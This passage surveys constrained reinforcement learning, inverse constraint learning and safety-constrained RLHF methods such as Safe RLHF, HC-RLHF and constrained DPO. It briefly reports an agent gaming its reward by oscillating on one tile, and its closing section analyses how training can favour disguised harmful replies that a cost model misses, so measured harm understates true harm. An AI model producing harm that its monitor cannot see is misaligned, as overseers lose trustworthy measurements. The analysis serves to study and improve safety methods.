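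In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the limit on F(s) to 0.1 rather than zero to avoid overly cautious policies. This permits roughly a one in ten chance of a single violation within the next few steps. Their convergence proof assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy, which is not true in general, and that the network can represent the multipliers exactly.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the trust-region approach to limits of this kind and aims to satisfy them with high probability. Like CPO, it needs a recovery step and a check on the length of each update, because approximation errors can produce a policy that breaks the limits.

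### What a learner has to know in advance

All these methods need a cost that the agent or its designers can measure, and a limit on it. Their other requirements differ:

| Approach | Also needed before training | Protection while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Nothing further | None guaranteed |
| CPO | A first policy within the budget | A bound on each update, often too loose to help |
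| Canary | A permitted share ε, and a cost that is above zero in more than that share of episodes | A bound like CPO's |
| Sauté | Costs that are never negative and that the agent can track as it acts | None |
| State-wise multipliers | A violation signal in every state | None guaranteed |

Canary's bound becomes infinite when costs are not discounted, as in the experiments above. Sootla and colleagues mention another family of methods, based on classical control theory. These methods make stronger assumptions, such as partial knowledge of how the environment works and an initial policy that is already safe.

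No method can guarantee zero violations if the agent can discover a danger only by encountering it. For example, two factories might be identical except that a certain lever speeds up production in the first and starts a fire in the second. A robot that has never pulled the lever has had the same experience in both factories, so it must behave the same way in both. If it ever pulls the lever, it will start a fire in the second factory, but if it never does, it stays safe and loses the faster production in the first. Nor can the robot simply avoid everything untried, because at the start of training it has tried nothing, not even standing still.

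The robot can escape this only with information from elsewhere. Suppose its designers tell it that each turn of a dial raises the temperature by at most one degree, and that the limit is 80 degrees. At 75 degrees, the robot can safely try up to five more turns, even if it has never made them before. It could not know this from the temperature reading and the limit alone.

Random dangers are even harder to handle, because an action can be harmless many times before it causes harm. After 300 episodes without a violation, a true violation rate of 1% per episode is still plausible at 95% confidence. The same statistical limit applies to held-out safety tests of language models.

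In practice, people often use physical safeguards to make up for the missing knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training begins. A barrier around it, or a switch that stops it when someone comes near, protects people whatever the arm does. Training in a simulator makes violations harmless, but the agent learns only about the dangers that the simulator includes. Ray and colleagues expect accurate simulators to be hard to build for tasks that involve people, so they expect more training to move into the real world, where violations do harm.

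## Learning a constraint from demonstrations

The methods described so far all need a measurable cost, but some limits don't have one, such as the proper gap for a car merging onto a highway. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such unstated limits from the behaviour of experts. The learner usually knows the reward and looks for cases where the experts passed over an option with a higher reward. If the experts are competent, something missing from the reward probably ruled that option out. Constrained training can then use the inferred limit like any other cost.

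### What a missed reward reveals

Suppose a driver can reach a depot by a bridge, a valley road or a hill road, with returns of −5, −7 and −8. Experts are good but not perfect, so a standard model has them choose each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. With no constraint, the probability that an expert takes the valley road is

e^−7 / (e^−5 + e^−7 + e^−8) = 0.11,

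while the bridge has a probability of 0.84. Now suppose an expert does take the valley road. If an unstated rule forbids the bridge, the probability of that choice was e^−7 / (e^−7 + e^−8) = 0.73, which is 6.4 times as high. The probabilities of independent demonstrations multiply, so three such trips favour the rule by a factor of about 262:

| Forbidden | Probability of the valley road | Likelihood of three valley trips, relative to no rule |
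|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 1 |
| Hill road | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Bridge | 0.73 | 262 |
| Bridge and hill road | 1 | 672 |

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) applies this reasoning to Markov decision processes. A route is a whole sequence of states and actions, and a candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Forbidding routes with a combined probability of m multiplies the probability of every remaining route by 1 / (1 − m). The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the share of unconstrained routes that would touch it at any point, which puts states, actions and features on the same scale.

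The method needs a known model of the environment with finitely many states, and the exponential formula is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Every demonstration must also satisfy the constraint. If one expert in a hundred crosses the bridge, the method can no longer infer that the bridge is forbidden.

### Likelihood alone forbids too much

The last row of the table has the highest likelihood, although the experts' avoidance of the hill road is weak evidence that the road is forbidden. This problem is general, because forbidding anything that no expert did makes the demonstrated behaviour more probable. The likelihood is therefore highest when the constraint forbids everything absent from the demonstrations.

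Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the candidate that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and the predicted journeys. When every demonstration follows the valley road, this divergence is minus the logarithm of that road's predicted probability. It falls from 2.17 to 0.31 when the rule covers the bridge, and to 0 when it also covers the hill road. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore leave the hill road open, but the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments would close it.

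This rule gives the same answer for one valley trip as for a hundred. More demonstrations still help, because they give the experts more chances to use whatever is allowed, and a single hill trip is enough for the rule to treat the hill road as allowed. If only the bridge is forbidden, experts take the hill road on 27% of trips, so the chance that none of ten trips uses it is 4%.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the goal would rarely have moved that way even if allowed. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method located the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden. It left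 some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because marking the others already made visits to them unlikely.

Another remedy is to start with a prior, which gives each possible constraint a probability, and update it with the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues review several Bayesian methods that do this. Suppose a rule's prior probability falls tenfold for each route it forbids. After three valley trips, the probability that the bridge is forbidden is 97%, while the probability for the hill road is only 20%. After eight trips, the probability for the hill road reaches 55%, which is reasonable because experts who were free to use it would probably have done so by then.

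Demonstrations from several tasks that share a constraint give stronger evidence about it. If another delivery makes the hill road the highest-reward route and the expert takes it, the road is allowed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Kim and colleagues built on this idea in 2023. In each round, the method trains one policy per task under the current constraint, then picks the constraint that penalises these policies most relative to the experts' policies, averaged over the tasks.

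A learner can also choose which tasks the expert demonstrates. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. Their algorithm draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds where on each boundary the uncertainty is greatest. The expert then demonstrates a path between a start and a goal chosen so that a short path has to touch the boundary there. For a simulated quadcopter, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. On three obstacles for a wheeled robot, accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1%. In these simulations, the demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the true constraint.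 People follow the edges of obstacles less precisely, so the advantage could be smaller with human demonstrators.

### Constraints as neural networks

A list of candidate states is useless for a robot with continuous joint angles. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 if an action is allowed in a state and near 0 if it is forbidden. They train it in a loop:

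1. Train a policy on the known reward, with a cost based on 1 − ζ and a budget close to zero, using the Lagrangian method.
2. Run the policy and record its episodes.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ on the experts' steps and lower it on the agent's.
4. Repeat until the agent behaves like the experts.

The direction of the adjustment comes from the same likelihood as before. If ζ of an episode is the product of its values at each step, the gradient is

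(average of ∇ log ζ over expert episodes) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's episodes).

In the three-route example, the first round raises the valley road's value with a weight of 1 − 0.11 = 0.89 and lowers the bridge's with a weight of 0.84. It lowers the hill road's value with a weight of only 0.04. But once the bridge is closed, the agent takes the hill road on 27% of trips, and the loop starts to close the hill road too. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for values below 1, which favours the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations.

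Training a policy is the slow step, so the method updates the network several times for each policy. It reweights the old episodes to match the current constraint, and stops updating once the constraint has changed too much for those episodes to be informative.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and collect rewards on certain tiles. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on a single tile and earned more than the expert. With the learned constraint, it drove around the track. Two simulated robots also learned to stay out of a forbidden region behind them, although moving backwards was easier. In these tests, a variant of a well-known imitation method did equally well.

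### Learning without unsafe data

In this loop, the agent does things the experts avoided until the network marks them as forbidden, so it has to train where violations do no harm. Methods that learn from stored data avoid this problem, but the main earlier method, ICSDICE, needs records of behaviour that may be unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs only safe demonstrations.

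One method first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then takes a short stretch of an expert's path, varies the actions at random and predicts the results. If a variation would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, including an estimate of the rewards still to come, the method treats it as a constraint violation.

The justification is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert's path is the best one allowed, and a variation earns more without breaking the constraint. Joining the variation to the best allowed continuation would then give an allowed path better than the best one, which is impossible, so the variation must break the constraint. For the three routes, this means the bridge is forbidden, since −5 is better than −7, but it gives no reason to close the hill road. The proof requires a stronger assumption about the experts, who must now be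 optimal rather than just good.

The method also learns from the expert's path. If the path is optimal, any small change that would raise the return must violate a limit. A point where a small change would have raised the return therefore probably lies on the constraint's boundary.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned and true forbidden regions in four mazes, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The new method averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, the violating steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8, while the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. For another, violations fell from 82.3 to 15.3 and the return rose. The new method's constraint learner used 50,000 steps of expert data, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of worse behaviour.

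If the designer knows everything about the constraint's form except one number, a single demonstration can be enough to estimate it. For a half-cheetah robot with a wall at −3, a version of the method estimated the wall's position as −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same wall, the estimate was −2.05, apparently because the demonstration was further from optimal. The predictions are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the variations lead.

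### Limits that experts meet only on average

All these methods infer constraints from what experts never do, so they cannot recover a budget. For example, an expert who runs the can-collecting robot at exactly 0.1 rescues a day searches on a low battery about 45% of the time. A method that identifies only forbidden actions would therefore put no limit on these searches.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost whose expected total must stay within a budget d. They assume a known reward and a single constraint, and they fix d in advance, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number changes nothing. The procedure alternates between two steps:

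1. Find the policy with the highest return whose expected cost is at most d, and add it to a collection.
2. Choose a new cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the expert's expected cost at or below d.

For the robot, the first step starts with no costs and finds the policy that always searches. The second step must give this policy a high cost without taking the expert's above 0.1. If costs cannot be negative, the best choice is to put all the cost on low-battery searches, because the two policies differ most there. These searches take up 10% of the expert's discounted time, so a cost of c each gives the expert an expected total of 0.10 × c / 0.5 = 0.2c a day, which reaches 0.1 at c = 0.5. This is also the true expected cost of each low-battery search, since half of them end in a rescue. Always searching now has an expected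 total cost of 0.25, which is over the budget, and the next round of training finds the expert's policy.

The calculation gives the right result because the expert uses the whole budget. If the expert had only 0.05 rescues a day, the method would infer a cost of 1 per search, which would reflect the expert's caution rather than the actual limit.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a policy equivalent to the expert's if only one policy achieves the expert's return. Their practical version loses this guarantee. It raises the cost of a weighted mixture of the collected policies, instead of the policy with the lowest cost, because this optimisation problem is easier to solve. It also gives less weight to episodes that resemble the expert's, since raising the cost of those episodes conflicts with the limit on the expert's cost.

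### Telling a constraint from a missing reward

An expert may avoid the bridge because a rule forbids using it, or because it has a toll that the learner's reward leaves out. If the toll lowers the bridge's true return to −9, the expert takes the valley road with probability 0.67, compared with 0.73 under a ban, so three demonstrations barely distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters for later behaviour because a driver with a toll pass should use the bridge if the toll is the only reason to avoid it.

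Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For this reason, most methods assume the reward is known. This makes the problem manageable, but any error in that reward carries over into the learned constraint.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method for learning constraints from experts who want different things but obey the same rules. MOCI sorts unlabelled demonstrations into a preset number of types. For each type, it learns how much weight the experts give to known features, such as grass or rock underfoot. It also searches for states that all the types avoid, and forbids a state if doing so makes the demonstrations more likely.

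On a five-by-five grid where some simulated experts preferred grass and others rock, MOCI learned a constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Separating the experts by type does not seem to account for most of this gain. In another comparison, over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI's error was 0.0233 with two types and 0.0267 with one. Learning the reward weights, which both versions do, may matter more.

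MOCI also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither type of expert had any reason to go there. The result depends heavily on the threshold for adding a constraint. Shah and colleagues say setting this threshold is arguably the most critical step, and they give its usual range as 0.01 to 2.

### The point of no return

Even with perfect demonstrations and the right reward, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall at the end of a road needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it is only 30 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet but certainly will. Control engineers call the states in which failure has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of all states from which failure is unavoidable.

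Qadri and colleagues prove that ICRL recovers the tube. An expert who never hits the wall never enters the tube either, since a crash would follow. "Avoid the wall" and "avoid the tube" therefore have the same best policies, and no safe demonstration can show which one the expert was following. In the idealised version of the method, the learned cost of a state is the logarithm of the ratio between how often an unconstrained agent visits it and how often the expert does, which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The proof assumes that the expert acts randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube, or that there are enough tasks for the demonstrations to cover those states collectively.

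They checked this on two versions of a simulated car-like robot that had to avoid a round obstacle. One could change its speed and heading quickly, the other only slowly. The regions learned from about 200 demonstrations per version resembled the tubes computed by a separate solver, and the region was larger for the slower-responding version. The difference had not shown up before because most earlier studies used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

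The tube depends on the demonstrator's brakes and steering, which limits transfer to other machines. A lorry that brakes half as hard as a car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a car trained on the lorry's constraint would have to keep twice the distance it needs. A perfectly agile demonstrator's constraint transfers without loss, because its tube is just the failure set. A moderately agile demonstrator's constraint can make a less agile machine too cautious, because that machine has to avoid every state from which it would unavoidably enter the demonstrator's tube.

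Anwar and colleagues had more success with transfer. They used the constraint learned from a four-legged robot to train a simple point-like robot and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, and both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than unconstrained agents. For the point-like robot, the constraint depended only on position, so it could not have captured anything like braking distance.

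Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the car and the lorry, this gives the car's boundary of 40 metres, and adding machines with better brakes would move the boundary closer to the wall. They have not tested the idea.

For the demonstrator's own machine, the tube is often more useful than the failure set, because a warning that comes after the last chance to brake is worthless. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to build a safety filter, which changes a controller's action as little as possible to keep the machine out of danger. The learned constraint labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and the filter learns from these labels. They compared it with a filter trained on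 the true labels:

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a plane | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The robot moving on a plane had demonstrations only near the obstacle, so the learned constraint also covered open space further away. The quadrotor's result was poor partly because training used a shortcut, choosing actions from a coarse grid instead of retraining the filter in every round. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels.

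## Constraints stated in words or judged by people

A constraint can be learned from demonstrations only if experts have already done the task within the limit. It is often easier to write the rule down, as in "don't step on the lava", or to judge whether an agent's behaviour was acceptable. But a training algorithm needs a number at every step, which written rules and human judgements don't provide. Researchers therefore usually train a cost model to predict that number, and a constrained algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian uses the predictions as costs.

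### From a sentence to a cost

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, built a cost model from two existing language models. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule to a plain statement of what it prohibits.
2. A program describes the agent's current observation in words, using templates.
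3. A smaller language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
4. The cost is 1 if the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of rules, teaching it which rules prohibit the same thing. This raised the share of violations it caught from 86.6% to 98.0%, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. At these rates, in 1,000 steps with 50 violations, the model would catch 49 and raise five or six false alarms.

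The test worlds were a grid with lava, water and grass, and a flat area where a robot drives to goals among hazards. Agents trained on predicted costs followed the rules about as well as those trained on hand-written costs, and better in some tasks. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may explain the better results, because a penalty on risky but permitted moves makes an agent more cautious. On a map with one safe path through lava, the agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 when the first step was left out. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether an observation broke the rule worked less well, but both models are now several generations old.

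The method still requires someone to write the program that describes observations, and a rule about anything the program's templates omit can never trigger a cost. Writing this program is easy for lava on a grid, but for an insulting gesture it may be as hard as writing the cost by hand. The method also handles only prohibitions, because it counts any observation that resembles the rule as a violation.

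### Rules about a whole run

One observation isn't enough to tell whether an agent has broken the rule "don't touch lava more than three times". Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 rules for *From Text to Trajectory*, many of which depend on the history of a run. Some limit a count, and others depend on the order of events, such as "no grass after lava". A few require arithmetic: the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on each lava tile and 2 on each grass tile, regains 1 on water, and must not die.

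The Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) turns a written rule into one vector and the agent's run so far into another. It learns from runs paired with rules that they broke. Training moves the vector of a run at the moment of violation towards the vector of the rule, and moves the vectors of earlier steps and of unrelated runs away from it. TTCT then flags a violation when the similarity between the run's vector and the rule's vector exceeds a threshold.

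An agent learns little from a cost that arrives only when it violates the rule. If it dies on its seventh lava tile, the first six contributed just as much. TTCT therefore also assigns smaller costs to the steps before a violation. One network predicts a total cost between 0 and 1 from the rule alone. A second network predicts a cost for each step, using the step's vector weighted by its similarity to the rule. Training makes the step costs add up to the total.

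Neither network is trained on labels of how dangerous each step was, and the two predictions only have to agree with each other. How the cost is divided among steps therefore depends heavily on the similarity scores. The examples Dong and colleagues show look sensible. Under a rule that allows eight touches of lava, ordinary floor gets almost no cost, lava gets more, and the eighth touch gets the most. In the health-points example, lava gets a higher cost than grass.

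The table gives the share of episodes in which agents broke their rule. (FOCOPS is another constrained algorithm.)

| World and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without costs for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot, PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
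| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

TTCT had fewer violations than the hand-written cost in every row, with similar or higher rewards. It can't detect violations more accurately than the program that enforces the rules, so its advantage probably comes from the earlier warning. The last column supports this, because removing the early costs increased violations in five of the six rows. In the remaining row, removing them halved the reward. A hand-written cost that rose with every lava tile would have been a fairer comparison. Even with TTCT, agents in the grid world broke their rule in more than a quarter of episodes.

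### Safe RLHF

No template can describe everything that makes a chatbot's reply harmful, so developers ask people to judge the replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

When annotators compare responses with a single overall ranking, each has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more. If a user asks how to commit a crime, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two judgements. Its 70 annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, where safe means that it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They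 then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings, using the standard Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

A lead of one point thus means that people prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%.

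The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but rankings determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. The safety labels fix the zero point. When A is the more harmful response of a pair, the training loss is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of 2 then means a predicted 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

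In the final stage, PPO trains the language model on both scores, which are assigned at the end of each response. A multiplier λ balances the two, as in other Lagrangian methods. Dai and colleagues update its logarithm, so λ stays positive. They also penalise departures from the original model.

The experiments date from 2023 and used Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also preferred the final model to the original. Based on its ratings, it would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

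Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved them less than the adjusted multiplier did.

### What an average score permits

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, so they instead limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

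Because these costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average exactly −3, so a model that gives a harmful answer every tenth time can meet the stricter budget. The budget is also harder to interpret than a limit of 2% harmful responses, because an average score of −3 can only be understood by reference to the cost model.

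### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test with prompts kept out of training. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The trained model then answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm releases the model only if

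average + t × (standard deviation) / √m

is within the budget. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution. The factor t depends on the permitted probability of error, δ, and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and many answers.

Suppose the budget is 0, the average cost is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 answers, the upper bound is −0.01 and the model passes. With 1,000 answers, the bound is +0.03, so the same model fails for lack of evidence.

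Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average exceeds the budget is at most δ. The proof treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail, for example when people reword requests to evade detection. In 30 trials with δ = 10%, no released model was over budget. GPT-4 compared answers from an HC-RLHF model and a Safe RLHF model to 100 prompts, and judged the HC-RLHF answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

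The guarantee concerns the cost model's scores, which are even harder to interpret in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without safety labels. A score of zero therefore need not match the point where people start to consider a response harmful.

### Training without separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF trains three networks: the reward model, the cost model and the language model. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) need to train only two. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

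DPO relies on a formula for the policy π that maximises reward r when a penalty of strength β discourages departures from the original model π₀. This policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Solving for r shows that the difference in reward between two responses is β times the difference in their values of log(π/π₀). A model trained to match people's comparisons therefore represents the rewards implicitly in its probabilities.

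A constrained problem needs the best policy for r − λc, and nobody has collected comparisons for that combination. Du and colleagues first train one model on the helpfulness comparisons, which gives the differences in r. For any second model π, the formula then implies a difference in cost:

difference in c = (difference in r − β × difference in log(π/π₀)) / λ.

They train the second model so that these implied costs match the harmfulness comparisons. Suppose that β = 1, λ = 3, and the original model is equally likely to give response A or B. If A is more helpful by 2 points, the first model gives A 88% of the time. If A is also more harmful by 1 point, the second model's log-odds of giving A, x, must satisfy (2 − x) / 3 = 1. So x = −1, and the second model gives A 27% of the time. A reward difference of 2 − 3 × 1 = −1 would give the same probability.

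Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the constraint violation both approach zero with enough training rounds and human labels, provided the comparisons cover the possible responses well. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from all training rounds. Its error bound grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of just ten pieces, so the bound is too large to be useful for a real language model.

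The theorem also assumes fresh human safety labels in every round. The experiments avoided this expense by using either a fixed λ or a multiplier adjusted with a cost model from Safe RLHF. The new models did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, when scored by Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models. Safe RLHF's final model still did better on its own test prompts, but training it takes much more memory.

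### A fixed penalty that starts at the budget

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multiplier methods guarantee the limit only on average over training, and that nobody can average large language models. They fix λ and maximise

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d).

Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one is zero below the budget. For the delivery robot with a fast and a slow route, an ordinary penalty with any weight above 10 makes the slow route best for every trip. With the new penalty at the same weights, the best policy takes the fast route on exactly a quarter of trips, which uses the whole budget.

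If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the best policy from exceeding the cost budget by more than ε. A policy that meets the budget incurs no penalty, so exceeding it is worthwhile only if the extra reward, which is at most R, covers the penalty. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the weight must be at least 100.

Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using R. The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Despite its name, the method limits the average cost, not the cost of each response. When the average is near the budget, small errors in estimating it can switch the whole penalty on and off.

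Pandit and colleagues also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model. Ranking two safe responses raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the rankings can push a safe response's cost above zero. This count assumes that each label enters the loss once, but in the loss Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes both responses' labels, so ten comparisons contribute 20 label terms. If the model can score each response freely, minimising that loss never gives a safe response a positive cost unless annotators ranked it as more harmful than an unsafe one.

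The cost model nevertheless performed badly in their tests. It passed only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts passed at least 714. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. For example, the cost model flagged a reply that advised calling a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned picking a lock. Their own cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled responses, passed 786. The prompts came from their own test set, which may have favoured their model, but it also did much better on XSTest, an outside benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words.

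People compared the resulting chatbot with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new chatbot's response less harmful in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. The two models differ in both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison cannot show which of them helped.

### Robots trained in imagined video

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt at a task with other attempts from the same starting point. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The constrained version that Girgis and colleagues applied to driving normalises rewards and costs separately in this way, then combines them with the multiplier.

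*SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to robot arms that act on camera images and instructions in everyday language. The robot trains inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen next, so it can learn from collisions without any real ones occurring. One network is used to assess from the generated frames whether the task is succeeding. A second network, trained on simulated runs, half of which contained collisions, predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

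The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. If contact is certain at three steps and impossible at the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. But the benchmark counts any contact as a failure, so meeting the budget guarantees nothing about the collision rate.

*SafeDojo* increased the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest competing method. When obstacles were in positions not used for training, it was only competitive with the strongest method that didn't use a world model. On a real robot arm, it had the best average results across five tasks.

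### Changing the balance after training

The balance between reward and cost can also change after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, which adjusts the balance while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights. Pandit and colleagues also use best-of-N, a simpler approach in which the model writes several responses and a selection rule keeps the best-scoring one. In their tests, ten responses were enough.

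Selection after training still depends on the accuracy of the scores. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are harmful, and a filter catches 70% of those and passes every safe response. The filter then passes 93% of all responses, of which 90 points are safe and 3 are harmful, so about 3.2% of the responses that reach users are harmful.

### When the cost model is wrong

The algorithm enforces the budget on predicted costs, so the multiplier cannot respond to violations that the cost model misses. Suppose the cost model misses 30% of harmful responses at random and raises no false alarms. A measured rate of 1% then means a true rate of 1% / 0.7 = 1.43%. A designer who knows the miss rate can hold the true rate to 1% by lowering the budget to 0.7%.

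Training can favour the harmful responses that the cost model misses. If two harmful responses earn the same reward and the cost model flags only one, the other has the higher penalised reward, so training favours it. Raising the multiplier widens the gap in penalised reward.

For example, suppose the cost model catches every blunt harmful response and misses every disguised one. At first, 7% of responses are blunt and harmful and 3% are disguised and harmful, so the miss rate is 30%. Training then reduces the measured rate to 1%, which can happen in several ways:

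| What training changes | Blunt | Disguised | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Both kinds fall in proportion | 1% | 0.43% | 1% | 1.43% |
| Only blunt responses fall | 1% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Disguised responses replace blunt ones | 1% | 9% | 1% | 10% |

The measured rate is the same in the last three rows, so it no longer gives an upper limit on the true rate. The held-out test in HC-RLHF cannot distinguish these rows either, because it uses new prompts but the same cost model to score the answers.

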